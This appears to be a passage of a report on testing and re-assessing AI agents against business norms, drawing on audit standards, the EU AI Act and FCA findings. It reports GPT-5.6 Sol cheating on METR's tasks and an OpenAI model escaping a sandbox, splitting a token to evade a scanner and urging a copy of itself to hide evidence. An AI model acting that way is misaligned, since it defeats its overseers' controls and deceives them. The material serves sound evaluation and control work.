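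When two balances don't agree, an agent that must reconcile them before it can finish the month may also have an incentive to enter an adjustment with no real transaction behind it. The check would pass, but the books would be less accurate than if the agent had reported the difference. An indicator such as "all accounts reconciled by the fifth of the month" would reward this. To catch it, someone would have to trace the adjusting entries back to documents, as an auditor does with a sample of payments.

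Public Accountant presents the result as a failure for the models, which date from mid-2025. The test is therefore weak evidence of how accurately the latest models keep books. In another company-run test, DualEntry, which makes accounting software, gave 19 general-purpose models 101 accounting tasks. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that the best model was 77.3% accurate. If it had that chance of getting each task right and errors were independent, it would complete ten in a row correctly only about 8% of the time. In practice, errors are often related, since a model that misunderstands prepaid insurance will probably make the same mistake with prepaid rent.

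DualEntry's co-founder concluded that companies need controls and validation around such models. This is sensible, but it also suits a company that sells accounting software. Penrose's design uses a full year of real accounts, so it comes closer to measuring what an employer would want to know than a list of separate tasks does.

### One model, three results

Researchers may agree on what an agent did but disagree on how to count it. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which one scoring decision changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

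METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a human would need, not how long the model runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

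GPT-5.6 Sol often passed tasks by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task did not allow. METR calls this cheating and detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
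|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Which one to use depends partly on what someone wants to know. A company that wants an agent to work within the rules should probably count cheating as failure. But this may understate the model's ability, because it might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it had found no way to cheat. Counting cheating as success gives the result a company would see if it checked only whether the agent passed the test.

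Leaving the runs out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. All three methods count undetected cheating as ordinary success. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR states that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

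### How reliable automated judges are

People cannot read every trace in experiments of this size, so researchers often have language models judge them. In 96.5% of runs in Li and colleagues' benchmark, at least three of the four judges agreed on whether a violation had occurred. But no person checked their verdicts, and judges that share a blind spot can agree and still be wrong.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports an extreme case from a benchmark for customer service agents, where a judge's verdicts matched its own earlier verdicts 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's built-in scoring only 56.2% of the time. This doesn't show whether the judge or the built-in scoring was wrong. Built-in scoring often checks whether the agent completed the task, which an agent can do while breaking company policy.

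Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, tested a flight-booking agent that had to follow 20 rules. Software could check most of the rules, but a language model helped to judge four of them, including whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a booking. In a sample, the model reported violations in 77% of instances and human reviewers in 20%. Measured against the reviewers' judgments, the model raised 121 false alarms and missed four violations.

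These figures imply a sample of about 205, in which the judge correctly flagged about 37 violations. It found about nine-tenths of the violations, but fewer than a quarter of its flags were right. The two human reviewers had helped write the paper, and other people might have drawn the line elsewhere, but the gap between 20% and 77% is too large to be explained by a difference in strictness. Mishra and colleagues later rescored their results using fixed rules.

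Judges can also agree with human reviewers on most runs while missing most of the violations. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three language models agreed with human reviewers on 24 of 30 runs (80%) from one benchmark, but found only one of the five violations the reviewers had found. A judge that never reported a violation would have agreed with the reviewers on 25 runs.

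Researchers use a statistic called Cohen's kappa to allow for this. If *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side reports a violation, then

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the insurance study, the committee disagreed with the reviewers on six of the 30 runs and missed four of the five violations, so it must have flagged three runs, one of them correctly. Chance agreement is therefore (5/30 × 3/30) + (25/30 × 27/30), or about 0.77, and kappa is 0.14.

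Other studies report much better agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a language model judged whether responses broke a written guideline. The model agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), an automated judge and a person made 941 decisions about how agents had carried out 50 tasks. Two runs of the judge differed from each other about as often as either differed from the person. *SecRespond* (2026) compared language models with a security expert as graders of agents' responses to cyberattacks, but the grades measured competence rather than compliance with norms.

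| Study | What the judge assessed | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Breaches of a flight-booking agent's rules | About 39% | About 0.1 |
| *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* | Policy violations in whole runs | 80% | 0.14 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Breaches of a written guideline in single responses | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| *SkillForgeBench* | Specific points in how an agent did a task | 96% | 0.90 to 0.91 |
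| *SecRespond* | Specific checkpoints, graded in points | 98% within one point | 0.94 (weighted by size of error) |

The percentages in the first row are calculated from the counts above. The studies used different judges, tasks and reviewers, so the table can't show why some judges did better. One likely reason is that the last two studies divided the work into specific points. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) supports this explanation by comparing several kinds of question within one study. Three people labelled 200 samples of coding agents' work, and language models agreed with them strongly on narrow matters, such as which files an agent had read. The models agreed with them much less on whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required the models to track every action through a long log and assess the combined result.

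A company would probably get more reliable answers from a judge by splitting the question of whether the purchasing agent's order was "properly authorised" into three: whether the approver's limit covered the amount, whether the approval named the vendor and whether the price had changed since. The company could then combine the answers itself. But it would again have to choose what the norm consists of. A judge could answer all three questions correctly without considering whether the approver had a private interest in the vendor.

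The company should also have people review some of the runs that the judge passed. In the insurance study, reviewing only the three flagged runs would have uncovered two false alarms but none of the four missed violations.

### How closely the tests resemble real work

Violation rates from these experiments do not estimate how often agents break rules at work. In every scenario in Li and colleagues' benchmark, a target conflicts with a rule, but most purchases involve no such conflict. If one order in 200 did, and the agent broke the rule in 30% of those cases, it would break the rule in 0.15% of all orders. Even that rate could be serious if the violations included the largest contracts.

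Li and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test for this reason. They also note that their agents have no long-term memory, lasting relationships with users or colleagues. Each model attempted each version of a scenario only once, with settings chosen to make its behaviour as predictable as possible, so the results don't show how much an agent's conduct varies between attempts.

The motorway simulation was also unrealistic because its drivers never adapted to the norms. The same quarter of them ignored every speed limit, however strict. AccountingBench used real records, which makes it more realistic than an invented company, but the records were historical, so vendors could not answer questions about invoices or complain about late payments.

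An agent may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned substantially about the evaluation environment. Recognizing a test could make an agent more careful than usual or lead it to treat the test as a puzzle in which any method is acceptable. A single violation rate doesn't show which has happened.

Some evidence suggests that such misconduct also occurs outside tests. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol and told METR about incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get round restrictions. In some, it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents. It would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer because, as with the purchasing agent's flags, the fall might only mean that violations had become harder to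 detect.

A company can make its tests more realistic by replaying past orders and adding a few in which acting honestly means missing a deadline or a savings target. It should give the agent the same instructions, tools and memory as in daily use, but send its orders to a dummy system. These tests would still not show how vendors and managers respond to the agent, so the company would also have to check a sample of real orders once the agent is in use.

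## Reassessing an agent after it changes: standards, law and recorded cases

Replaying past orders shows how one version of an agent behaves. If the company later changes the model, instructions or tools, it has to decide whether the old result still applies. Auditors make a similar decision every year to avoid retesting controls that still work as they did. Their standards let them skip a test under certain conditions, and a company would have to know that its agent meets the same conditions before relying on an old test.

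### When auditors may rely on an old test

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, allows a strategy called benchmarking for fully automated controls. The auditor tests the control once to set a baseline. In later years, the auditor may conclude without repeating the test that the control still works, provided it has not changed since the baseline. The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective and continue to be tested.

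This is reasonable because software isn't prone to human lapses such as fatigue or shortcuts. If last March a program held back an invoice that had no order, it should hold back the same invoice this March, provided the program hasn't changed. The auditor can check for changes by looking at the dates on which the company's programs were compiled. But a program may also depend on tables and settings. The PCAOB standard gives the example of an interest calculation that relies on a table of rates. The approval rule likewise relies on a table of spending limits, so raising a manager's limit from EUR 5,000 to EUR 50,000 changes what the rule permits without changing its code.

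The US standard doesn't specify how long a baseline lasts. The auditor has to consider, among other things, how well the company controls its software and the consequences of an error. In a blog post, the consulting firm Protiviti (2022) describes three years as generally appropriate, with a new baseline after any significant change in configuration. It also warns that benchmarking is typically unsuitable for high-risk areas such as revenue.

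The international standard, ISA 330, covers both manual and automated controls, and it limits how long auditors can rely on an earlier test of a control. AUASB's *ASA 330 The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks* (2015) is an Australian version of it. If auditors want to use evidence about a control from an earlier audit, ASA 330 requires them to find out whether the control has changed significantly since then. They must do this through observation or inspection as well as by asking staff. If a change affects the relevance of the old evidence, they must test the control again that year. Otherwise, they must test it at least once in every third audit. They must test controls over the most serious risks every year.

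Both standards also cover controls that stop working because they stay the same when circumstances change. The PCAOB describes a control that was designed for a file containing only positive amounts and fails once somebody starts entering credits. Under ISA 330, auditors must consider whether leaving a control unchanged creates a risk when circumstances are changing. The approval query that assumed one order per purchase failed in this way when the agent began to split orders.

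The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) proposed revisions to ISA 330 in August 2026. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the revisions would clarify when auditors may use evidence from a previous period and allow them to rely on tests of controls alone in some lower-risk cases. At present, auditors must also examine transactions or balances wherever the amounts are material, which can reveal errors even if a control test is out of date. Without that check, it would matter more whether the control had changed. To compensate, the IAASB proposes that auditors evaluate whether their evidence is sufficient and document more of their reasoning.

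In its work plan, the IAASB (2026) aims to complete the revised standards in the last quarter of 2027. The standards would apply to accounting periods that begin about 18 months after approval, so auditors will probably work under the existing rules until at least 2029.

### Whether the control is still the same

The approval rule in the payment system is an ordinary program that restrains the agent, and it stays the same when the agent's model is replaced. But if the agent itself compares the order, receipt and invoice, then the agent is the control, and a new model changes the control. The case for benchmarking such a control is weak even without an update, because a language model may treat the same invoice differently on two occasions.

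The old test may no longer be useful even when the program is unchanged. The PCAOB standard distinguishes deficiencies in operation, where a well-designed control does not work as intended, from deficiencies in design, where a control would miss its objective even if it operated as designed. When an agent splits a purchase to avoid approval, the approval rule still operates as designed. Repeating last year's test would give another clean result because that test covers only operation.

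A new model also raises the problem of who controls the change. According to the PCAOB standard, benchmarking can be especially effective for purchased software if the vendor doesn't let customers modify the code, since changes are then unlikely. Changes may be likely in a model that runs on an AI company's servers, even though the customer can't modify it, because the supplier can, perhaps without renaming it. The customer therefore needs a fixed version number or a contract that requires the supplier to announce updates.

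Auditors face a similar situation when an outside provider runs part of a company's information system. The provider's auditor tests the provider's controls and reports on a particular period. If significant time has passed since that period, the company's own auditor must ask management about later changes. The PCAOB lists signs to look for, including new contracts, different data from the provider and errors in its processing. A company could use the same list for its model supplier, but it would have to compare the agent's results over time to notice unannounced changes.

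Prompts are easier for the company to control, but they are also very easy to change. A manager can alter the three-way match by adding one sentence, "accept a delivery note as proof of receipt", and the dates of the compiled programs would not reveal the edit. The company should keep old versions of prompts, require someone to review changes, and test each change as it would test a change in code. Even a short edit can need thorough testing, since adding the word "not" can reverse a rule.

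A new tool may let an agent bypass the control. Suppose the approval rule checks every new order, and the company gives its agent a tool for amending orders that managers have already approved. The rule's program and the agent's model are unchanged, but money can now leave the company without being checked, through a route the baseline does not cover.

New permissions can remove the isolation that Schneider requires of a check. An agent that gains write access to the list of approved vendors can add a vendor and then order from it. An auditor would therefore have to test who can edit the list before relying on the old baseline.

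A company can give the agent a new task without changing any part of the system. An agent that moves from buying paper to hiring consultants uses the same match, but a receipt for consulting may only mean that a manager clicked a button. The control still formally meets the condition that it has not changed, but the old test is poor evidence for the new task because it showed that the match worked for goods that somebody could count.

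### An update in the middle of the year

Suppose a company updates its agent on 1 July, and the deviation rate rises from 0.5% to 8%. The probability that a sample of 59 payments contains no deviations is

0.995⁵⁹ ≈ 74% before the update, and

0.92⁵⁹ ≈ 0.7% after it.

An auditor who tested the control in May would therefore probably have found nothing wrong. The July update could not have affected that result, so the result is not evidence of how the control performed in the second half of the year. The auditor would need a separate reason to believe that the update left the control's performance unchanged.

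A clean sample from after the update would be much more informative, because it is about 100 times as likely if the rate stayed at 0.5% as if it rose to 8%. At the higher rate, even a sample of 36 payments would have a 95% chance of including at least one deviation.

The average for the whole year can hide the change. In the earlier example of a match that failed in December, equal monthly volumes give an average of 4.25%, which is within a tolerable rate of 5%. The auditor should therefore treat the update as the start of a new population and sample from it separately.

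Under the AUASB version of ISA 330, an auditor who tests a control partway through the year has to obtain evidence about significant changes after that point and decide what further evidence the remaining months need. For an agent, "changes" should include any of the kinds described above, because an auditor who asks only about the approval program will be told that it hasn't changed.

How much of the year the auditor must cover depends on the purpose of the test. Under the PCAOB standard, an opinion on a company's controls refers to a single date, usually the end of the year, and the supporting evidence may cover less than twelve months. But an auditor who relies on a control when checking the accounts needs evidence for the whole period of reliance. If the company repairs its agent in October, its controls may well be effective on 31 December, even though the agent had made three months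 of payments under a failing control.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also requires a new assessment after certain changes, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but would not normally include an agent that buys office supplies. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

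Article 43(4) requires another conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with its current user. Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

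Suppose a provider sells a system that ranks job applicants. Correcting a spelling mistake in its menus would not be a substantial modification. A new model that ranks older applicants less accurately could be one, because it may affect compliance. If the provider starts offering the same system to choose which employees to dismiss, the purpose has changed, even if nobody has altered the software. The definition does not depend on whether the change involves a model, a prompt or a tool, so it avoids some of the difficulty of deciding whether a control is technically the same, which auditors face.

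Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For example, the provider might document a monthly retraining procedure and the range within which accuracy will stay. If accuracy then fell outside that range, the provider would struggle to show that it had determined the change in advance.

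The exception is useful because it lets the provider do some of the work while it can still test the system without affecting anyone. A purchasing company could also test planned changes in advance, either voluntarily or once the Act's high-risk rules apply to other systems it uses. It might test its approval rule with limits of EUR 2,000 and EUR 10,000, and later choose any limit in that range without a full new test. Planning helps less with a new model whose behaviour nobody can predict, because the company can decide in advance how to test the model but still has to wait for the results.

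The definition is also hard to apply, because a provider must work out whether a change affects compliance before it knows if it needs a new assessment, and this may require much of the same testing. A provider that wants to avoid the expense has a reason to conclude quickly that compliance is unaffected. Someone other than the team that made the change should therefore review that conclusion.

### How OpenAI brought back a paused model

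OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a new model, trained to work on its own for very long periods, that defeated controls which had restrained earlier models. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

In one case, a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The contest's rules called for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those rules instead. It was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block such outside access, but after about an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox and made the submission.

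Earlier models had given up on this step because they were less persistent, and their failure to escape had probably made the sandbox look stronger than it was. If a company tests a control only against its present agent, the result applies only to that agent, and the company cannot assume that the control will hold against a more persistent one.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model because it detected an authentication token, a piece of text that gives access to a system. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never found the complete token. This resembles an agent splitting a EUR 9,000 purchase, except that the model wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was trying to get round the scanner. Anyone reading the full trace could have seen why the token was split, but the scanner checked only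 whether a token was present.

OpenAI then changed several things before restoring limited access:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, which OpenAI had found to be a weakness.
- It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user then decides whether the alarm was false and the work may continue.
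- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a few situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

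This is a useful test, but the report gives no counts or rates. Past incidents also cannot show how the monitor will handle a new kind of failure. The model did not always repeat its earlier actions in the replays, partly because of randomness, so a replay without an alert may only mean that the model acted differently that time.

Reviewers could also disagree about severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but it timed out and never ran. A reviewer who counts only damage would rate this as minor, but one who wants to know what the agent is willing to do might rate it as more serious. The choice resembles the scoring decisions in METR's evaluation, and a company should make it before looking at the results.

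OpenAI made its first safeguards deliberately cautious and has been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Each adjustment changes the control and could let through something caught in the replay test, so OpenAI would have to repeat the test to know whether the earlier result holds for the current version.

### What the FCA found at British firms

On 19 October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, published examples of how these firms use AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports 20 short case studies. The case studies create no new legal requirements, and the FCA intends to revise them as the technology develops.

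Some firms had failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Others added governance only after deploying a system. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* explains that these firms had no clear way to raise a problem or challenge a decision when risks emerged, and that adding the arrangements later left gaps in accountability. With such a gap, a buyer who notices a purchasing agent making odd changes to orders might not know who has the authority to switch it off.

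The FCA's examples of better practice also include firms that manage their suppliers to anticipate model updates and plan for them, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report. Under the FCA's approach, a firm remains responsible for a system it bought from someone else, so it cannot excuse a failed control on the grounds that the supplier changed the model.

These examples show what a regulator has seen and what it considers good practice, but not how common each failing is or how much harm it caused. Still, they come from real firms, and the failure to adapt monitoring is what one would expect if a firm treated its first approval of a system as permanent.

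UK policy is broadly moving away from one-off approval. According to Freshfields (2026), the Mills Review, a July 2026 study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, identified a need to move on from validating systems at the point of deployment. In the speech that accompanied the examples, the FCA called for "continuous, conditional assurance" of agents and said that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near-misses. Near-misses, such as the command that timed out at OpenAI, are useful for reassessment because they can reveal a weak control before it causes harm.

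Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Most of these firms may therefore not yet face the hardest cases. The person who reads such an agent's advice is one of the controls on it. If the firm later lets the agent act by itself, it removes that control, even if the model, prompt and data stay the same.

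Such a change can also alter the firm's legal position. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports the FCA's warning that a product that needs no authorisation at first may come within the scope of regulation as it develops. The FCA is particularly concerned about agents that move from giving information to moving money or arranging loans. A firm's list of changes that require a review should therefore include new activities as well as new software.

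### How often to test again

Testing an agent after every change can take a lot of reviewers' time and produce many false alarms. Suppose a company makes 26 changes a year, most of them small edits to the prompt. After each change, a reviewer examines a sample of payments, taking ten minutes per payment. The table assumes that the true deviation rate stays at an acceptable 0.5%. The third row covers a company that takes samples only after the six changes that affect the model, tools, permissions or tasks.

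| When and how the company tests | Payments reviewed per year | Hours of work | Samples that fail by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all 26 changes: 59 payments, no deviations allowed | 1,534 | 256 | 6.7 |
| After all 26 changes: 93 payments, one deviation allowed | 2,418 | 403 | 2.1 |
| After six major changes: 93 payments, one deviation allowed | 558 | 93 | 0.5 |

With the smaller sample, the company would investigate or stop a good agent six or seven times a year. The larger sample reduces this to about two, but takes 147 more hours. After enough false alarms, staff may start to treat a failed test as bad luck and draw another sample. This would make the test unreliable, because an agent with a true deviation rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing a single sample of 59, but about a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten.

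The company in the third row saves most of the reassessment time, but it may have misjudged one of the other 20 changes, such as a small prompt edit that turns out to matter. A list of triggers also misses changes that nobody knows about, such as an unannounced update by the supplier or notes that the agent has gradually collected in its memory.

Continuous monitoring can catch many of these, and it costs little per payment when the query runs automatically. Suppose the company sets an alarm to go off when a batch of 100 payments contains three or more deviations. If 0.5% of payments are deviations, a batch sets off the alarm about 1.4% of the time. At 8%, it does so about 99% of the time, so the company would almost certainly learn of the July update's effect within a batch or two. But a new way round the control, like the split orders, may not set off the alarm.

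These methods work best together because each covers a weakness of the others. The company can run the automatic query on every payment and have people review samples after major changes. It should also set a date by which it will take a new sample even if nothing seems to have changed. The limit of three audits in ISA 330 would be hard to justify for an agent whose supplier replaces the model several times a year, and a few months seems more sensible. The hours spent on these checks should depend on what a failure could cost, so a company whose agent buys only stationery can accept much more uncertainty than one whose agent signs service contracts.

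### A procedure for revising a mapping

If a test shows that the indicator no longer represents the norm, the company has to revise the mapping. Following a fixed sequence of steps helps prevent people from adjusting the query until the numbers look right. Suppose that on 4 May the company gives its agent the tool for amending approved orders. A manager approves an order for EUR 6,000, and the next day the agent raises it to EUR 9,000. The company's query finds an approval dated before the original order, so it passes the order.

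1. Detect the change. The company keeps a dated list of the agent's model, prompts, tools, permissions and tasks, and the entry for 4 May prompts a review. It also tracks figures that might reveal a change nobody recorded, such as the share of orders amended after approval. It can switch the new tool off during the review without stopping the whole agent.

2. Return to the norm. Before anyone edits the query, the control's owner rereads the written definition, under which a person with enough authority must approve the item, supplier and price. The new tool raises a question the definition did not settle, namely whether an approval covers a later change in price. The company decides that it covers reductions but not increases.

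3. Sample cases that the indicator passes. A reviewer draws 59 orders at random from those that have passed since 4 May, and compares each invoice with what the manager actually approved. In four of them, the agent had raised the price without asking. That is 6.8% of the sample, and the true share probably lies between about 2% and 16%. The range is wide, but it is more than enough to show that the query needs repair.

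4. Revise the mapping. The new query compares the approved amount with the final amount on the invoice, not just the dates. A new runtime check holds back any amendment that would raise the price until a manager approves it. The company updates the written definition at the same time, so that the next reviewer doesn't have to work out the rule from the code.

5. Test the revision on old and new behaviour. On orders from before 4 May, when the agent could not amend anything, the old and new queries should nearly always agree. Any difference points to an error in the new query or a breach that the old one missed. On later orders, the new query should flag the four known violations and pass harmless amendments, such as discounts. It also needs cases that its authors have not seen, because a query written to catch four particular orders will naturally catch those four. Testers should look for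 other routes to the same result, for example by having the agent cancel an approved order and issue a dearer one. They should run each test several times. If the agent misbehaves in half of its runs, a single run will miss this half the time, but five runs will all miss it only about 3% of the time.

6. Record who approved the revision. The record should give the person's name and the date, the versions of the model and prompt, the tools and permissions in use, the test results, and any part of the norm that the indicator still doesn't cover. ISA 330 similarly requires auditors to document their conclusions when they rely on a control they tested in an earlier audit. The company then recalculates past results with the new query. If it installs the query in August and reports only from then on, the indicator will seem to fall suddenly in August, when the agent had in fact been raising prices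 since May.
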